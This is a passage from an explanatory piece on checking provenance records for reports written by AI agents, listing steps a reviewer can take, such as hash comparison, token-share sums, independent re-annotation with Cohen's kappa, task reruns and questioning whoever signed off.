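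Xexéo's idea of generating the public statement from the record would be worth copying directly, because the two would then always match. For the heating report, the statement might read: "AI agents wrote this report under the name Mira. About 15% of the text comes from last year's report by another agent, Vera. Nobody has signed off on it." A company that saw the last sentence before publication would probably have someone check the figures.

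### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who didn't fill in the record can test it as follows:

1. **Check the version.** Compute the hash of the report and compare it with the one in the record.
2. **Check the dates.** The declared purpose should be older than the dispute. If it isn't, look at what the other fields say before accepting the one that the company relies on.
3. **Add up the shares.** The model shares come to 750 + 250 = 1,000 tokens, and the text shares to 600 + 250 + 150 = 1,000. A shortfall means that some passage has no source.
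4. **Look for copied answers.** Change one fact on paper, such as the byline, and ask the person who filled in the record which fields they would change. If they would also change the authored-text field, they may have been guessing it from the byline.
5. **Fill in the fields again, independently.** The researchers behind *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had three experts read complete logs of failed tasks and separately name the agent responsible, and only then discuss the cases that they had marked as uncertain. A company should keep the first answers as well, because a consensus hides how hard a case was.
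6. **Measure the agreement over many records.** Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If two reviewers agree on 90% of fields and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In Farrag and Saber's study, a second person who couldn't see the first person's answers reached 0.81 and 0.75 on two questions, though with only 13 and 12 items.
7. **Rerun the task to test claims about influence.** If someone says that the report would have been just as good without O-2, run the task several times without it. Asking a language model to imagine the result is cheaper but unreliable. When Lu and colleagues tried this on a planning task, the model's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it expected success where the real system failed. A rerun can mislead too if another agent does the same job, because removing either one may then make no difference.
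8. **Ask the person who signed off what they checked.** Even a genuine review may concentrate on something other than errors. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 code-review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% were about defects. If a manager at the property company approves the heating report, the reviewer should ask which figures the manager compared with the bills.
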